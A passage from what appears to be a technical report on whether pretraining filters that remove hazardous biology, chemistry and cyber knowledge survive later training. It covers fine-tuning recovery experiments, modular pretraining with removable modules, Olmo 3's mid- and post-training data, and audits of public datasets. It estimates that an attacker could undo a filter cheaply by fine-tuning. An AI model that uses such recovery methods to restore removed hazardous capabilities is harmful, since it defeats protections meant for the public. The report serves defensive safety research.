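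Fine-tuning on the removed families then brought back nearly everything. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the most expensive case cost less than $80 in computing. Maiwald and colleagues report that fine-tuning this model took 14 to 24 exaFLOPs, a count of arithmetic operations. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that is roughly 0.8 to 1.3 billion tokens. The same calculation gives a little over a billion tokens for the 650-million-parameter model and 300 to 500 million for the 150-million-parameter model. The two smallest models had recovered by the first check.

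Larger models needed a larger dose, though the range is too wide to show a difference between the two largest sizes. Larger models do learn more from each step, which is why Maiwald and colleagues had expected the opposite, but filtering also leaves them further behind. In earlier work on language models, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford found that the share of pretraining needed for recovery fell as models got larger. There is no settled explanation for the disagreement, and the protein results are not strong enough to resolve it because they come from one training run per model.

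Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering is selective but not durable when the missing data is easy to get. It is fair to assume easy access for their models, since viral protein sequences are mostly public. They also estimate that anyone with suitable text could reverse the Deep Ignorance filter for under $100. This estimate assumes that 305 million tokens restore the lost performance, but O'Brien and colleagues report that amount as the most they tested. If full recovery takes much more, the estimate is too low, though only a very large error would change the practical conclusion.

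### Removable modules

Another approach lets the model learn the hazardous subject in a part that the developer can switch off. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues developed it at the software company AE Studio with researchers from Anthropic, and present it in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026). In a summary on Anthropic's alignment blog, they describe its purpose as restricting or extending access according to a user's need and trustworthiness.

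The model has a large core and a small extra module for each sensitive subject, repeated in every layer. The output of a layer's processing block is

$$h_{\text{out}} = E_{\text{core}}(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_i m_i E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

where each $m_i$ is a switch, set to 1 or 0, for the module $E_i$. In the main experiment, text labelled as virology always updated the virology module and updated the core only half of the time. General text always updated the core. After training, setting a module's switch to 0 removed most of what the model had learned about its subject. The developer gets several versions of a model from a single training run, whereas filtering would need a separate run for each.

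The main experiment used a model with 800 million parameters and 16 billion tokens of general text. The four extra subjects were virology, cyber security, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, with about 40 million tokens each. Roland and colleagues included ordinary research papers in the general text so that the model already knew the format. This avoids the problem with PubMed in the medical experiment, because a lower loss on virology papers can't come simply from learning what papers look like.

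After switching off the modules, Roland and colleagues fine-tuned the model on about half a million tokens from each removed subject. It resisted recovery about as well as a model trained on filtered data, whereas fine-tuning mostly reversed unlearning applied to a finished model. In an earlier experiment with children's stories, they expressed each model's loss as the fraction of its training that the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same loss. On story topics the models should not know, a little fine-tuning raised the filtered model from 0.78 to 0.87, the modular model from 0.77 to 0.86, and the unlearned model from 0.84 to 0.98, which is almost full recovery. The starting values are high because one topic in children's stories shares most of its language with the others.

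The test is mild. Roland and colleagues describe it as modelling an attacker with limited means, and they expect larger amounts of fine-tuning data to produce partial recovery even in filtered models. The test also gets milder as models grow, because they scaled the training data with model size, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, but always fine-tuned on the same half a million tokens. If the four subjects had equal shares, that was about a fifth of the text on each subject in the smallest model's original training and about 0.2% in the largest model's. This drop in the relative amount of fine-tuning data partly explains why the larger models were more resistant.

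Anthropic calls the results preliminary and has not used the method in any released model. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how fine-tuning or RL would affect the separation between modules. The developer would presumably have to keep sorting data by subject in every later stage. If training on a virology problem in an RL environment updated the core, it would put virology knowledge in the part of the model that can't be switched off.

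### Comparing the doses

Three of the experiments measured how much additional training text a filtered model needed to match an unfiltered one. The table lists that amount beside the number of tokens in the filtered model's original training.

| Experiment | Model size | Test of recovery | Dose in tokens | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, filter only | 6.9 billion | Biology questions | More than 305 million | More than 0.055% |
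| Glarou and Jaggi, filter only | 1.03 billion | Loss on medical papers | 100,000 | 0.0005% |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filter with suppression | 1.03 billion | Loss on medical papers | 2.09 million | 0.01% |
| Maiwald and colleagues, filter only | 3 billion | Loss on viral proteins | About 0.8 to 1.3 billion | About 0.2% to 0.4% |

The table omits OpenAI's fine-tuning of its own gpt-oss models because, as O'Brien and colleagues point out, OpenAI did not report the number of examples or steps.

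For models protected only by a filter, estimates of how much text undoes the filter differ by a factor of about ten thousand, so no single figure applies generally. Much of this spread comes from differences in how recovery is measured. Answering questions about rare facts is closer to what a hazard filter is meant to prevent than achieving a low loss on a type of document. The 305 million tokens from Deep Ignorance are therefore the best available reference point for a language model, although they are only a lower bound on the amount needed.

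A developer's later-stage data reaches that dose when its hazardous share is at least

$$s = \frac{305 \text{ million}}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens in the stage. For the 50-billion-token mid-training mix in Deep Ignorance, $s$ is 0.6%. For a stage as long as Microsoft AI's 3.55 trillion tokens, it is 0.009%, or about one token in 12,000. A million reasoning traces averaging 5,000 tokens, an assumed length, would need a share of 6%, which is implausible for a general set but quite possible for one built around biology. A few thousand chat examples can't reach the dose at all.

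The unfiltered Deep Ignorance mix probably contained more than 305 million tokens of hazardous text. The classifier flagged an estimated billion tokens in the mix at its 0.5 threshold, and more than two-thirds of those would have to be false positives for the true amount to be lower.

### From concentrated to diluted text

Equal doses of hazardous text can have different effects, most obviously because their concentration differs. In the fine-tuning test, the model trained on biology papers at every one of about 10,000 steps. The Deep Ignorance mid-training stage had a similar number of steps, 11,921, but hazardous text would have made up only about 2% of the text in each. The rest would have pulled the parameters in other directions, which should make each hazardous token less effective, although the much higher learning rate early in mid-training has the opposite effect.

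Roland and colleagues have decent evidence that text on a sensitive subject can still teach a model about it when diluted with general text, though how much weaker the effect becomes is unclear. They repeated their main experiment with labels on only half of the data. The filter then missed about 20 million tokens on each sensitive subject, scattered through 16 billion tokens of general text, or roughly one token in 800. The filtered models predicted text on the excluded subjects as well as the unfiltered model had after 85% of its training. For the modular models, the figure was only 60%. The two methods had performed about equally with complete labels, so a complete filter would presumably have scored below 60% as well.

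Half of the text therefore taught the models much more than half of what they could have learned. The first examples of a subject usually lower the loss most. This suggests that a small amount of hazardous text in a large mix could do disproportionate harm. But the experiment spread the text over the whole of pretraining and measured loss, so the result may not fully carry over to question-answering after a short later stage of training.

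The Deep Ignorance fine-tuning test also used text unusually close to the WMDP benchmark, since the papers came from the collection on which the WMDP questions were based. A developer's data would rarely match WMDP so closely, so a hazardous document in a mid-training mix should raise the WMDP score less, on average, than one of those papers. It might still raise the real hazard by as much, since WMDP covers only some of the relevant knowledge.

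Attackers can choose their training settings as well as their text. Glarou and Jaggi used whichever learning rate and schedule recovered the medical loss fastest, and all of these researchers tested the models straight after training on the excluded subject. A developer sets the learning rate for other purposes and usually trains the model on other material afterwards, which may overwrite some of what the model learned. Both of these make ordinary training less effective than an attack at restoring knowledge of a subject.

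The form of the data probably has the opposite effect. The fine-tuning texts were research papers, but fine-tuning sets and many mid-training mixes contain questions, answers and worked explanations. Papers seem to be an inefficient way to teach a model to answer questions. In the medical experiment, the suppressed model matched the unfiltered one on PubMed text after 2.09 million tokens but still lagged behind the filtered model on exam questions after about 16 million. Text that states a fact as the answer to a question, in several different ways, should need fewer tokens. None of these experiments compared the two forms directly, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

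A mid-training token on a hazardous subject probably restores less of the filtered knowledge than a token in a deliberate attempt to restore it, perhaps several times less. This difference would matter for a mix of 50 billion tokens with a hazardous share near 0.6%, but much less for a stage of several trillion tokens, which could contain ten or a hundred times as many hazardous tokens. If the protein results apply to language models, larger models may also need more hazardous tokens to regain the knowledge, which makes the comparison with Microsoft AI's trillion-parameter model especially uncertain.

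### Fine-tuning on ordinary data

In the Deep Ignorance tests with harmless data, neither encyclopedia articles nor screened multiple-choice questions undid the filter. O'Brien and colleagues also mixed encyclopedia articles into the biology papers, which did not speed up recovery.

The protein results seem less reassuring at first sight. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered 3-billion-parameter model to predict the effects of mutations, using only laboratory data on non-viral proteins. The filter would have allowed all of this data. The model's average correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of its gap to the unfiltered model. On a separate set of 16 viral tests, the same training closed 33% of the gap.

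However, those percentages compare a fine-tuned model with one that had no fine-tuning. When Maiwald and colleagues gave the unfiltered model the same non-viral training, it also improved and stayed 0.091 ahead of the filtered model. The original gap works out at about 0.116, so the non-viral data reduced the filter's effect by only about a fifth. Most of the gain came from getting better at the task, which helps a model with or without filtered pretraining data.

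The gap between the two fine-tuned models shows that the filter still has an effect. However, the rise from 0.141 to 0.214 shows that a hazard test at the end of pretraining can understate what the released model can do with viral proteins, even when every later document is harmless.

None of these tests used later-stage training data from a real release. An unscreened mid-training mix or fine-tuning set could have a larger effect than any of these tests, because it may contain the facts the filter removed.

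## Olmo 3: what a fully published pipeline adds after pretraining

Most developers don't publish the data they use after pretraining, so outsiders can't check how much of it covers hazardous subjects. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, released the Olmo 3 family of models in late 2025 with the data from every stage, and the European Open Source AI Index calls the accompanying data sheets well documented. The Abu Dhabi research institute IFM published its K2 Horizon models with their training data more recently, in September 2026, according to CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code*. Olmo 3 is still a good case to study because the paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists the components of each stage by size and origin.

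The models have 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, and Ai2 pretrained them on 5.9 and 5.5 trillion tokens, respectively. About three-quarters of that text is web pages and 14% is academic PDFs. As far as the main text shows, Ai2 didn't filter any of it for hazardous knowledge. Olmo 3 can therefore show what a developer might add after filtering its pretraining data, but not how those additions would affect a filtered model.

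### The mid-training mix

Ai2 calls Olmo 3's mid-training mix Dolmino. It contains 100 billion tokens and covers mathematics, code, general questions and reasoning. An earlier mix of the same name, from *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), concentrated on mathematics.

| Component | Billions of tokens | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 22.4 | Top tenth of the pretraining pages by quality |
| Code | 20.0 | Half from public repositories, half rewritten by a model |
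| Mathematics | 19.2 | Mostly written or rewritten by models |
| Questions and answers | 13.9 | Written by models from forums, encyclopedia articles and web pages |
| Reasoning traces | 8.3 | Written by models |
| Instructions and worked tasks | 6.1 | Existing fine-tuning sets |
| New web crawl | 5.0 | Scientific, educational and general sites |
| Academic PDFs | 5.0 | Pretraining collection |

Models wrote or rewrote about half of the mix. The mix also contains several billion tokens of traces and instructions of the kind usually found in post-training, which a developer who screens such data only in post-training would miss.

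A filter on the pretraining corpus would already have covered the ordinary web pages, PDFs and repository code, but not the new crawl or the question sets, which seem the most likely of the remaining components to contain hazardous science. The crawl and question sets total 18.9 billion tokens. If 1.6% of that were hazardous, they would contain about 305 million hazardous tokens, the amount that did not fully undo O'Brien and colleagues' filter.

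That share is plausible, since their classifier flagged about 2% of mid-training documents even at its less sensitive threshold. But that rate includes false positives, and forum posts and encyclopedia articles are probably less hazardous than the academic papers in their mix.

### Academic papers in the long-context stage

After mid-training, Ai2 trained the models to handle long documents, using 50 billion tokens for the smaller model and 100 billion for the larger. About a third of this text is long academic PDFs, or 17 billion tokens for the smaller model and 34 billion for the larger, compared with 5 billion in mid-training. The rest comes from the mid-training mix. A developer planning a hazard filter could easily overlook this stage because it isn't meant to teach any particular subject.

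Ai2 added exercises to documents that make up nearly half of the PDF text. It gave an earlier Olmo model important phrases from a paper, usually with short extracts, and the model wrote exercises about them. Some exercises involve counting how often a word occurs. Others restate the paper's content in simpler language, in forms such as flashcards, a school quiz or a conversation between a professor and a student.

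The PDFs belong to the collection that Ai2 used for pretraining, so filtering the whole collection would cover them. Filtering the finished pretraining mix might miss some of them, because that mix includes only 84 million of the collection's 101 million documents.

### The post-training sets

Ai2 trained two main versions of each model. Think writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Instruct answers directly. The post-training data for both is called Dolci. This table gives the number of examples for the 7-billion-parameter Think model and for Instruct.

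| Kind of data | Think, fine-tuning | Instruct, fine-tuning | Think, RL | Instruct, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 857,566 | 269,937 | 30,186 | 64,000 |
| Code | 669,354 | 328,614 | 23,110 | 20,000 |
| Chat and exact instructions | 448,769 | 446,371 | 51,573 | 87,950 |
| Science | 99,269 | 103,825 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety | 89,642 | 110,295 | 0 | 0 |
| Tool use | 0 | 227,579 | 0 | 0 |
| Other | 103,868 | 665,491 | 0 | 0 |
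| Total | 2,268,468 | 2,152,112 | 104,869 | 171,950 |

Between fine-tuning and RL, Ai2 also ran preference tuning, which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one. Think was trained on 200,000 pairs, roughly 21,000 of them on science, and Instruct on about 260,000, roughly 35,000 of them on science. In most pairs, a large Qwen model from Alibaba wrote the better answer and a very small Qwen model wrote the worse one.

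### Science questions

The largest question set in mid-training was made from Reddit posts. Ettinger and colleagues chose forums on academic subjects and had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, turn posts and their comments into multiple-choice questions. The mix includes about 100 million of these questions, or 5.9 billion tokens. Another 3 billion tokens come from questions an Alibaba model wrote about Wikipedia passages. The other 5 billion come from an existing dataset, Nemotron-CC.

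Rewriting can bring back a fact even when a filter has removed the page that contained it. Suppose a filter removed a textbook chapter on how the body breaks down caffeine. A student's forum post about the chapter could be rewritten as a question about which liver enzyme breaks down most of the caffeine, with the correct answer marked. The pretraining filter could not have caught this question, because it did not exist when the filter ran. The question also lacks most of the vocabulary that would help a filter detect the subject.

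The science questions used in fine-tuning come almost entirely from OpenThoughts3, a public dataset. Many of the Think examples repeat the same question with different worked answers, which limits how many facts the set can teach. If each question appears 16 times, as the mathematics questions from OpenThoughts3 do, there are only about 6,200 distinct science questions.

### Reasoning traces

Mid-training included 8.3 billion tokens of traces. Ettinger and colleagues generated about a billion of these with two OpenAI models, on mathematics, code and puzzles that a program can check. They used one of those models to clean up another 850 million tokens of existing mathematics traces. The remaining 6.5 billion came from public collections, which also cover the natural sciences. In fine-tuning, the traces for science questions came from Alibaba's QwQ-32B, and those for chat and safety prompts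 came from DeepSeek R1, another open-weight Chinese model.

A trace can contain far more information than the question it answers. For an exam question about which of four compounds dissolves best in water, the trace might include the structure of each compound, how chemists make it and what it reacts with. A filter that checked only the questions would miss all of this.

The model that writes the traces can also reintroduce excluded facts if its own training data wasn't filtered for hazardous material, even when every question and source document is harmless. The developer would have to filter the finished traces or use a model that also lacks those facts.

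Safety examples could also bring filtered facts back, though this is speculative. They include harmful requests and attempts to trick a model, and are meant to teach it when to refuse. For Think, DeepSeek R1 wrote a reasoning trace before each answer. A trace explaining why a request is dangerous could mention some of the facts that make it so, and none of the filters that Ettinger and colleagues describe for this set would remove such a trace.

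The fine-tuning data probably contains too few science traces to undo a filter. At an assumed 5,000 tokens each, the 99,000 traces contain about 500 million tokens, and Ai2 trained Think on them twice, for a total of about 1 billion. Nearly a third of that text would have to be hazardous to reach 305 million tokens, which is implausible for a general science set. Mid-training and the long-context stage are the bigger concern in a pipeline like this one.

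### Tool-use records

Instruct also learned tool use from records of other models using tools. Each record contains the user's request, every tool call and its output, and the final answer.

About 22,600 records come from a GPT-4.1-mini agent that answered science questions using Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers. Some of the questions were about details in a paper's abstract or full text. Another 6,600 records come from a GPT-5 agent that searched Google and fetched web pages. In the remaining 200,000, language models invented the request, the tool's output and the answer.

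If an agent using real tools opens a paper that the pretraining filter removed, the recorded tool output puts passages from that paper back into the training data. Many developers train the model to predict only the agent's own words, not the tool output. In that case, the model would learn an excluded fact mainly from the agent's summary or quotation of what it found.

The 29,200 records with real tool output come to less than 300 million tokens, even at a generous 10,000 tokens each, and most of those tokens are surely harmless. Longer research tasks could raise the total, because each one may involve dozens of pages. Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* describes a research agent trained entirely in simulated search environments that the researchers own. A developer could filter the contents of such an environment before training, which nobody can do with the live web.

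### Reinforcement learning tasks

Olmo 3's RL data has no science category. The closest match is a set of college-level exam questions with answers by subject experts, which supplied 7,129 tasks for Think and 12,234 for Instruct. The model being trained doesn't see the expert's answer. A second model compares that answer with the attempt and returns a score. An excluded fact could therefore enter through the wording of the question or, depending on what RL can teach, through rewards for correct guesses. Ai2's training method ignores any question on which all attempts receive the same score, so a model that always fails a question learns nothing from it.

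Microsoft AI used far more science at this stage, with at least 640,000 chemistry and biology problems.

### Which filters Ai2 describes

| Stage | What the filters remove |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | Spam, adult sites, low-quality or non-English text, duplicates, and PDFs containing private personal data |
| Mid-training | Lower-quality web pages and code, some traces with wrong answers, and benchmark questions |
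| Long-context | The most and least compressible fifths of the PDF text, and benchmark questions |
| Fine-tuning | Examples with unclear licences, unfinished or repetitive traces, code that fails its tests, irrelevant requests, and benchmark questions |
| RL | Questions that are too easy, some that are too hard or badly written, and benchmark questions |

None of these is a hazard filter, and the main text of *Olmo 3* doesn't describe one at any stage. That doesn't prove that Ai2 didn't use one. The creators of the outside datasets may also have screened them, and OpenAI's models refuse some dangerous requests, which would keep certain answers out of the data. But Ettinger and colleagues describe their filtering in enough detail to include a limit of ten appearances per fictional character in part of the chat data, so they would probably have mentioned a hazard filter if they had used one.

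The quality filter may even favour clear explanations of hazardous subjects, because Ettinger and colleagues trained their quality classifier to prefer text resembling chatbot conversations and posts from a forum where people explain things in simple terms. They kept only the top 2.83% of the new crawl by this measure.

Ettinger and colleagues' treatment of personal data shows that more careful filtering is feasible at this scale. They ran a language model on the first page of each of about 156 million PDFs, used a smaller model to identify each document's type, and then removed 4.9% of the collection. A developer could check for hazardous content in much the same way, but would need to check more than the first page.

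### Short questions and long traces

A filter built for web pages may work badly on other formats, partly because document lengths differ. In the collections Ai2 drew on for its mid-training mix, web pages average about 1,370 tokens, Reddit questions average 58, and traces in the QwQ collection average about 10,900.

If listed terms occur independently and a document of a given length contains $\lambda$ of them on average, the chance that it reaches the two-term threshold of O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list is

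$$P = 1 - e^{-\lambda}(1 + \lambda)$$

Suppose that hazardous text contains one listed term per 100 tokens. A web page of average length would have about 14 listed terms, and the filter would almost certainly flag it. A 58-token question would have 0.58 on average, so the filter would flag only about 12% of such questions. If the filter required just one term, it would flag 44% of them, but also many more harmless documents.

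Long traces have the opposite problem. If harmless science writing contains an average of one listed term per 2,000 tokens, a trace of 10,900 tokens has a 97% chance of containing at least two. The densities are invented, and real terms tend to cluster, but the rule would still miss many short questions and flag many harmless traces.

A trained classifier should work better because it doesn't depend on a count. But a short question gives it little context, and the hazardous part of a long trace may be a few sentences among pages of arithmetic. Direct evidence is scarce, since the error rate of O'Brien and colleagues' classifier on real documents is unknown.

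The closest test in *Olmo 3* is a check for benchmark contamination. Ettinger and colleagues wrote a program to find test questions in the mid-training data, but its first version failed on DROP, a reading test with short questions about a passage. They fixed this by matching the question, answer and passage separately. They also found that the personal-data filter had to account for the type of document, since an employer's name is normal in a conference paper but private on a bank statement. Copied questions and personal details are easier to define than hazardous knowledge, so a hazard filter would probably need at least as much adjustment for each format.

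### Scores from stage to stage

Ettinger and colleagues report general test scores after each stage of base training. These scores give some idea of how much science the model learned from the later data, but they don't measure hazardous knowledge.

| Checkpoint | Science, 7 billion | Science, 32 billion | Mathematics, 7 billion | Mathematics, 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 64.0 | 72.3 | 23.5 | 48.4 |
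| After mid-training | 67.2 | 75.6 | 59.8 | 69.7 |
| After the long-context stage | 66.4 | 74.3 | 54.4 | 61.4 |

Mid-training raised scores on multiple-choice science and technology questions by only about three points, far less than it raised mathematics scores. The long-context stage slightly lowered the science and technology scores, even though its data included billions of tokens of academic papers. So either the models learned little from the papers, or these tests don't cover what they learned.

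Some of the science gain may come from practice with the multiple-choice format. In a smaller experiment, Ettinger and colleagues compared 10 billion tokens of web pages with a mix that was half web pages and half Reddit questions. The questions raised the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, from 55.6 to 58.8, but scores on questions that require a written answer fell from 53.4 to 52.5. If the Reddit questions had mainly supplied new facts, both scores should have risen, although the written-answer questions include reading exercises that don't depend much on stored facts.

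Post-training also changed how well the models recalled facts. Preference tuning raised scores on PopQA, a test of mostly obscure facts, by 3.9 to 4.8 points in both sizes of Think and Instruct. RL then lowered the scores by 1 to 6.6 points. The preference pairs are unlikely to contain many of the answers, so the models were probably using their existing knowledge differently.

Anyone can run WMDP on the successive checkpoints Ai2 has published, but the scores would be just as hard to interpret. A rise would be weak evidence of reintroduction, because the models probably learned much of the relevant material in pretraining. Running a hazard filter over Dolmino and Dolci, and having experts label a sample of flagged and unflagged documents from each component, would be more useful. This would require no model training and would show whether the hazardous share of the new crawl and the question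 sets is close to 1.6%.

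## Audits of public fine-tuning datasets

Several research groups have audited public fine-tuning collections, mostly to improve the data or to check that test scores were fair. They looked for conversations in which the assistant should have refused, prompts about cybersecurity, and questions copied from tests. None set out to measure hazardous knowledge, but anyone who wants to can learn from their methods and mistakes.

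### A safety classifier on two million conversations

Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing It in Post*, compared two of the largest public collections. Tulu has about 939,000 examples and leans towards mathematics, code and factual questions. SmolTalk has 1.04 million, mostly multi-turn conversations. To find out which examples make a better training set, the researchers labelled each one for subject, difficulty and quality. They also ran Llama-Guard 2, a Meta classifier that marks a conversation as safe or assigns it to one of 11 unsafe categories.

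Llama-Guard 2 flagged about 24,400 examples in Tulu (2.6%) and about 9,400 in SmolTalk (0.9%). The labelling process as a whole failed on up to 3% of examples. If those failures affected the safety labels, Tulu could have as many examples without a safety label as flagged ones.

Most of the flagged examples look harmless. In one from Tulu, an assistant gives medical advice, which the classifier flagged as specialised advice. In one from SmolTalk, a user wants help programming a casino-style game, which the classifier flagged as non-violent crime. Djuhera and colleagues attributed most of the flags to an over-cautious classifier and left a fuller safety analysis to others. They selected the 808,000 examples in their new, smaller collection by quality and subject, ignoring the safety labels.

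Llama-Guard 2 is a conduct classifier, which assesses whether an assistant should take part in an exchange, whereas a hazard filter assesses what a model could learn from the text. The medical advice may break a usage policy, but it teaches nothing about weapons. A neutral, accurate answer to a graduate-level virology question might teach a good deal, but a conduct classifier is unlikely to flag it because nobody in the exchange has asked for anything improper.

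*Token Buncher* (2025), a study of harmful RL, notes that classifiers generally don't treat WMDP's questions as harmful. The researchers had to rewrite the questions with malicious contexts before using them to test for harmful behaviour. Llama-Guard 2 could therefore flag few examples in a fine-tuning set even if the set contained every WMDP question with its answer. The 2.6% figure is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the hazardous share of Tulu.

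Assuming 500 tokens per example, two passes over Tulu come to about 940 million tokens. As with Olmo 3's science traces, nearly a third of those tokens would have to be hazardous to match the amount of hazardous text O'Brien and colleagues used in fine-tuning. That share is implausible because mathematics and coding make up about half of the examples. A smaller share could still restore some of the missing knowledge.

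### Prompts about cyber security

The closest thing to an audit by hazardous subject is a count by researchers at the networking company Cisco. Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) counted the cyber security prompts in eight public datasets while choosing training data for the cyber security assistant described in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*.

The audit used a keyword list followed by a classifier, much like the looser filter in Deep Ignorance. The list started with 795 terms, but 17 of them, including "sandbox" and "policy", no longer counted towards a match because they appeared in too many unrelated prompts. The classifier, a version of ModernBERT, sorted prompts into ten branches of cyber security. The table covers the five datasets with the most cyber security prompts.

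| Dataset | Examples | Keyword matches | Remaining after the classifier | Share of matches remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 | 939,343 | 17,264 | 13,083 | 76% |
| OpenOrca | 4,233,923 | 37,451 | 8,555 | 23% |
| Tulu 2 | 326,154 | 8,021 | 4,309 | 54% |
| WizardLM Evol Instruct | 70,000 | 1,479 | 1,198 | 81% |
| Nemotron chat | 39,792 | 806 | 711 | 88% |

The classifier rejected about a quarter of the keyword matches in Tulu 3 but more than three-quarters of those in OpenOrca (last column), so an auditor can't assume that a keyword list's error rate on one dataset will hold for another.

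About 1.4% of Tulu 3's prompts concern cyber security, but most of these are probably harmless. The examples that Weerawardhena and colleagues print include requests for a program that stores passwords safely and for a poem about security controls as the guardians of a fortress. Their ten branches of cyber security include legal compliance and staff training, and only a few, such as malware techniques, are close to what a hazard filter would target. They left out non-English prompts and did not examine the answers, so they would have missed an answer that explains an attack in reply to a vaguely worded question.

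### Questions copied from tests

Weerawardhena and colleagues also checked for benchmark contamination. They first looked for test questions that appear word for word in the training data. They then compared runs of eight words and flagged a question if more than half of it matched a training passage. To catch paraphrases, they used a program that represents each text as a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. Finally, they used a language model to judge whether pairs of similar texts really overlapped.

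The table shows the share of each test's questions found in a training set. CTIBench and CyberMetric test knowledge of cyber security, MATH contains competition problems, and HumanEval contains programming exercises. The similarity search left out near-identical texts, so it sometimes found fewer questions than exact matching did.

| Training set | Test | Exact match | Similar meaning | Confirmed by the language model |
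|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primus-Reasoning | CTIBench, types of software weakness | 83.1% | 91.5% | 74.9% |
| Primus-Reasoning | CTIBench, severity ratings | 83.1% | 78.4% | 72.6% |
| Open-Platypus | MATH | 97.8% | 99.8% | 91.0% |
| Tulu 3 | CyberMetric, 500 questions | 0% | 28.0% | 0.6% |
| Alpaca | CyberMetric, 500 questions | 0% | 33.2% | 2.2% |
| Tulu 3 | HumanEval | 0% | 100% | 46.3% |

The high figures for Primus-Reasoning and Open-Platypus were expected, because their creators had disclosed using material from these tests. These figures show that the method finds contamination where it exists.

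Similarity can be a misleading sign of overlap in a technical field, as the CyberMetric results show. The search matched 140 of the 500 questions to something in Tulu 3, but the language model confirmed only three. One of the printed matches pairs a test question about comparing text in a security check with an ordinary question about JavaScript comparison operators. The confirmed figures may be somewhat low, since Weerawardhena and colleagues describe using the language model on only a subset of the matches.

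Tulu's creators had already removed test questions by matching runs of words, yet the language model confirmed an overlap for almost half of the HumanEval exercises. Simple programming exercises resemble each other, so some of these overlaps may be coincidences. But a search for exact wording misses rewritten questions, and it would also miss rewritten hazardous facts.

Copied questions raise a score without a matching rise in skill. If a share $c$ of a test's questions appears in the training data, and the model answers a share $m$ of those correctly and a share $k$ of the others, its score is

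$$S = cm + (1 - c)k$$

Suppose a model correctly classifies 50% of the software weaknesses it has never seen and 95% of those it has memorised. If three-quarters of the test is in its training data, it scores about 84%. Its score on new weaknesses is still 50%, which is the relevant figure for judging whether it could help with an attack. Under the same assumptions, the 0.6% overlap between Tulu 3 and CyberMetric would raise the model's score by only about 0.3 points.

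Overlap doesn't always raise a score, however. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes a classifier that detects attempts to manipulate language models. Its developers found that 21.3% of the prompts in one of their tests overlapped with the training data. When they removed 199 exact copies from the test, the classifier's score went from 0.8229 to 0.8230. Perhaps a classifier that gives only a verdict on each prompt gains little from memorising a few hundred of them. The check is easy to repeat, and when a fine-tuning set contains WMDP questions, it is worth scoring the model on WMDP with and without them. Weerawardhena and colleagues did not include WMDP among their tests, so their results don't show whether these datasets contain its questions.

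### Searching Apertus's pretraining text

A different kind of audit starts with a list of dangerous terms and searches for every document that contains them. Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Getting Your Indices in a Row*, did this for Apertus, a family of open Swiss models. They built a search engine over 8.6 trillion of its 15.2 trillion training tokens, using less than 0.1% of the computing power used for training.

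The index covers the datasets used in the first phase of pretraining, some of which Apertus's developers also used in later phases. It contains no fine-tuning data. For the weapons-related part of their study, the researchers searched for 17 chemical terms from a book on chemical warfare agents and found about 3 million English documents containing at least one.

That number is a poor measure of hazard because the most frequent terms are common chemicals such as glycerine, and Altemir Mariñas and colleagues point out that most mentions would have nothing to do with making weapons. The rarer terms are more informative because some have few uses besides making weapons. These terms appeared in substantial numbers in non-English text, which much of the published work on hazard filters, including Deep Ignorance, does not cover.

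A search for listed names can't distinguish instructions from historical accounts. It also misses passages that describe a substance without using a listed name, and questions that give only its properties. An index is better suited to checking whether a known document got past a filter, because it covers all of the indexed text rather than a sample.

### The missing hazard audit

No published audit appears to have run a CBRN or cyber hazard classifier over a mid-training mix, a set of science questions, a collection of reasoning traces or an RL environment, apart from developers' reviews of their own data, such as Moonshot AI's. A less visible one may exist, but the easily found audits checked for other things.

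*Towards On-Policy Data Evolution for Visual-Native Multimodal Deep Search Agents* (2026) reports an audit that compared one fine-tuning dataset and two RL datasets with 2,586 test questions and 2,371 test images. The researchers found 51 possible copies, all images, and inspection showed that all 51 were false matches. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) describes a more elaborate audit of records of models doing cybersecurity tasks. Language models checked these records for leaked answers and for cheating on the scoring rule, and people reviewed the unclear cases. The developers were training models to be good at cybersecurity, so they had no reason to remove records for being hazardous.

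*An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes how the Apertus team screened its fine-tuning data. Volunteers labelled a sample, then the team tested several classifiers against those labels and ran the best one over the whole dataset. The filters covered licences, test questions and ideologically sensitive content, not hazardous knowledge, but the same process would suit a hazard audit well.

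The few checks for hazardous subjects are small or cover text other than fine-tuning data. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) used two language models, Claude and Gemini, to search 700 harassment prompts for chemical or biological content, and removed the two prompts they found. The search was meant to ensure that a model trained on these prompts had never seen the subject on which it would later be tested, but it covered only prompts, and both models could have missed the same items. *A Biosecurity Agent for Lifecycle LLM Biosecurity Alignment* (2025) applied hazard filters of increasing strictness to CORD-19, a large collection of coronavirus papers. Stricter filters removed more, and a middle setting kept most of the collection, but hazard filters already handle papers better than other formats.

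Ai2 has published everything Olmo 3 trained on after pretraining, and the Tulu and SmolTalk datasets are also public, so lack of access can't explain the gap in audits of public data.

### Hazardous text in safety data

An audit of fine-tuning data will find many of the most alarming examples in the safety training data, because developers need examples of dangerous requests to teach a model to refuse them. Some datasets also contain answers to these requests that a model should never have given.

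The simplest approach is to keep the requests and remove the harmful answers. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), which presents tools for measuring what open-weight models can do without their safeguards, did this with PKU-SafeRLHF, a public collection of rated answers. Its version of the dataset includes harmful requests but only answers rated safe. A request usually names a goal but not the method, so it should teach a model little about how to achieve the goal.

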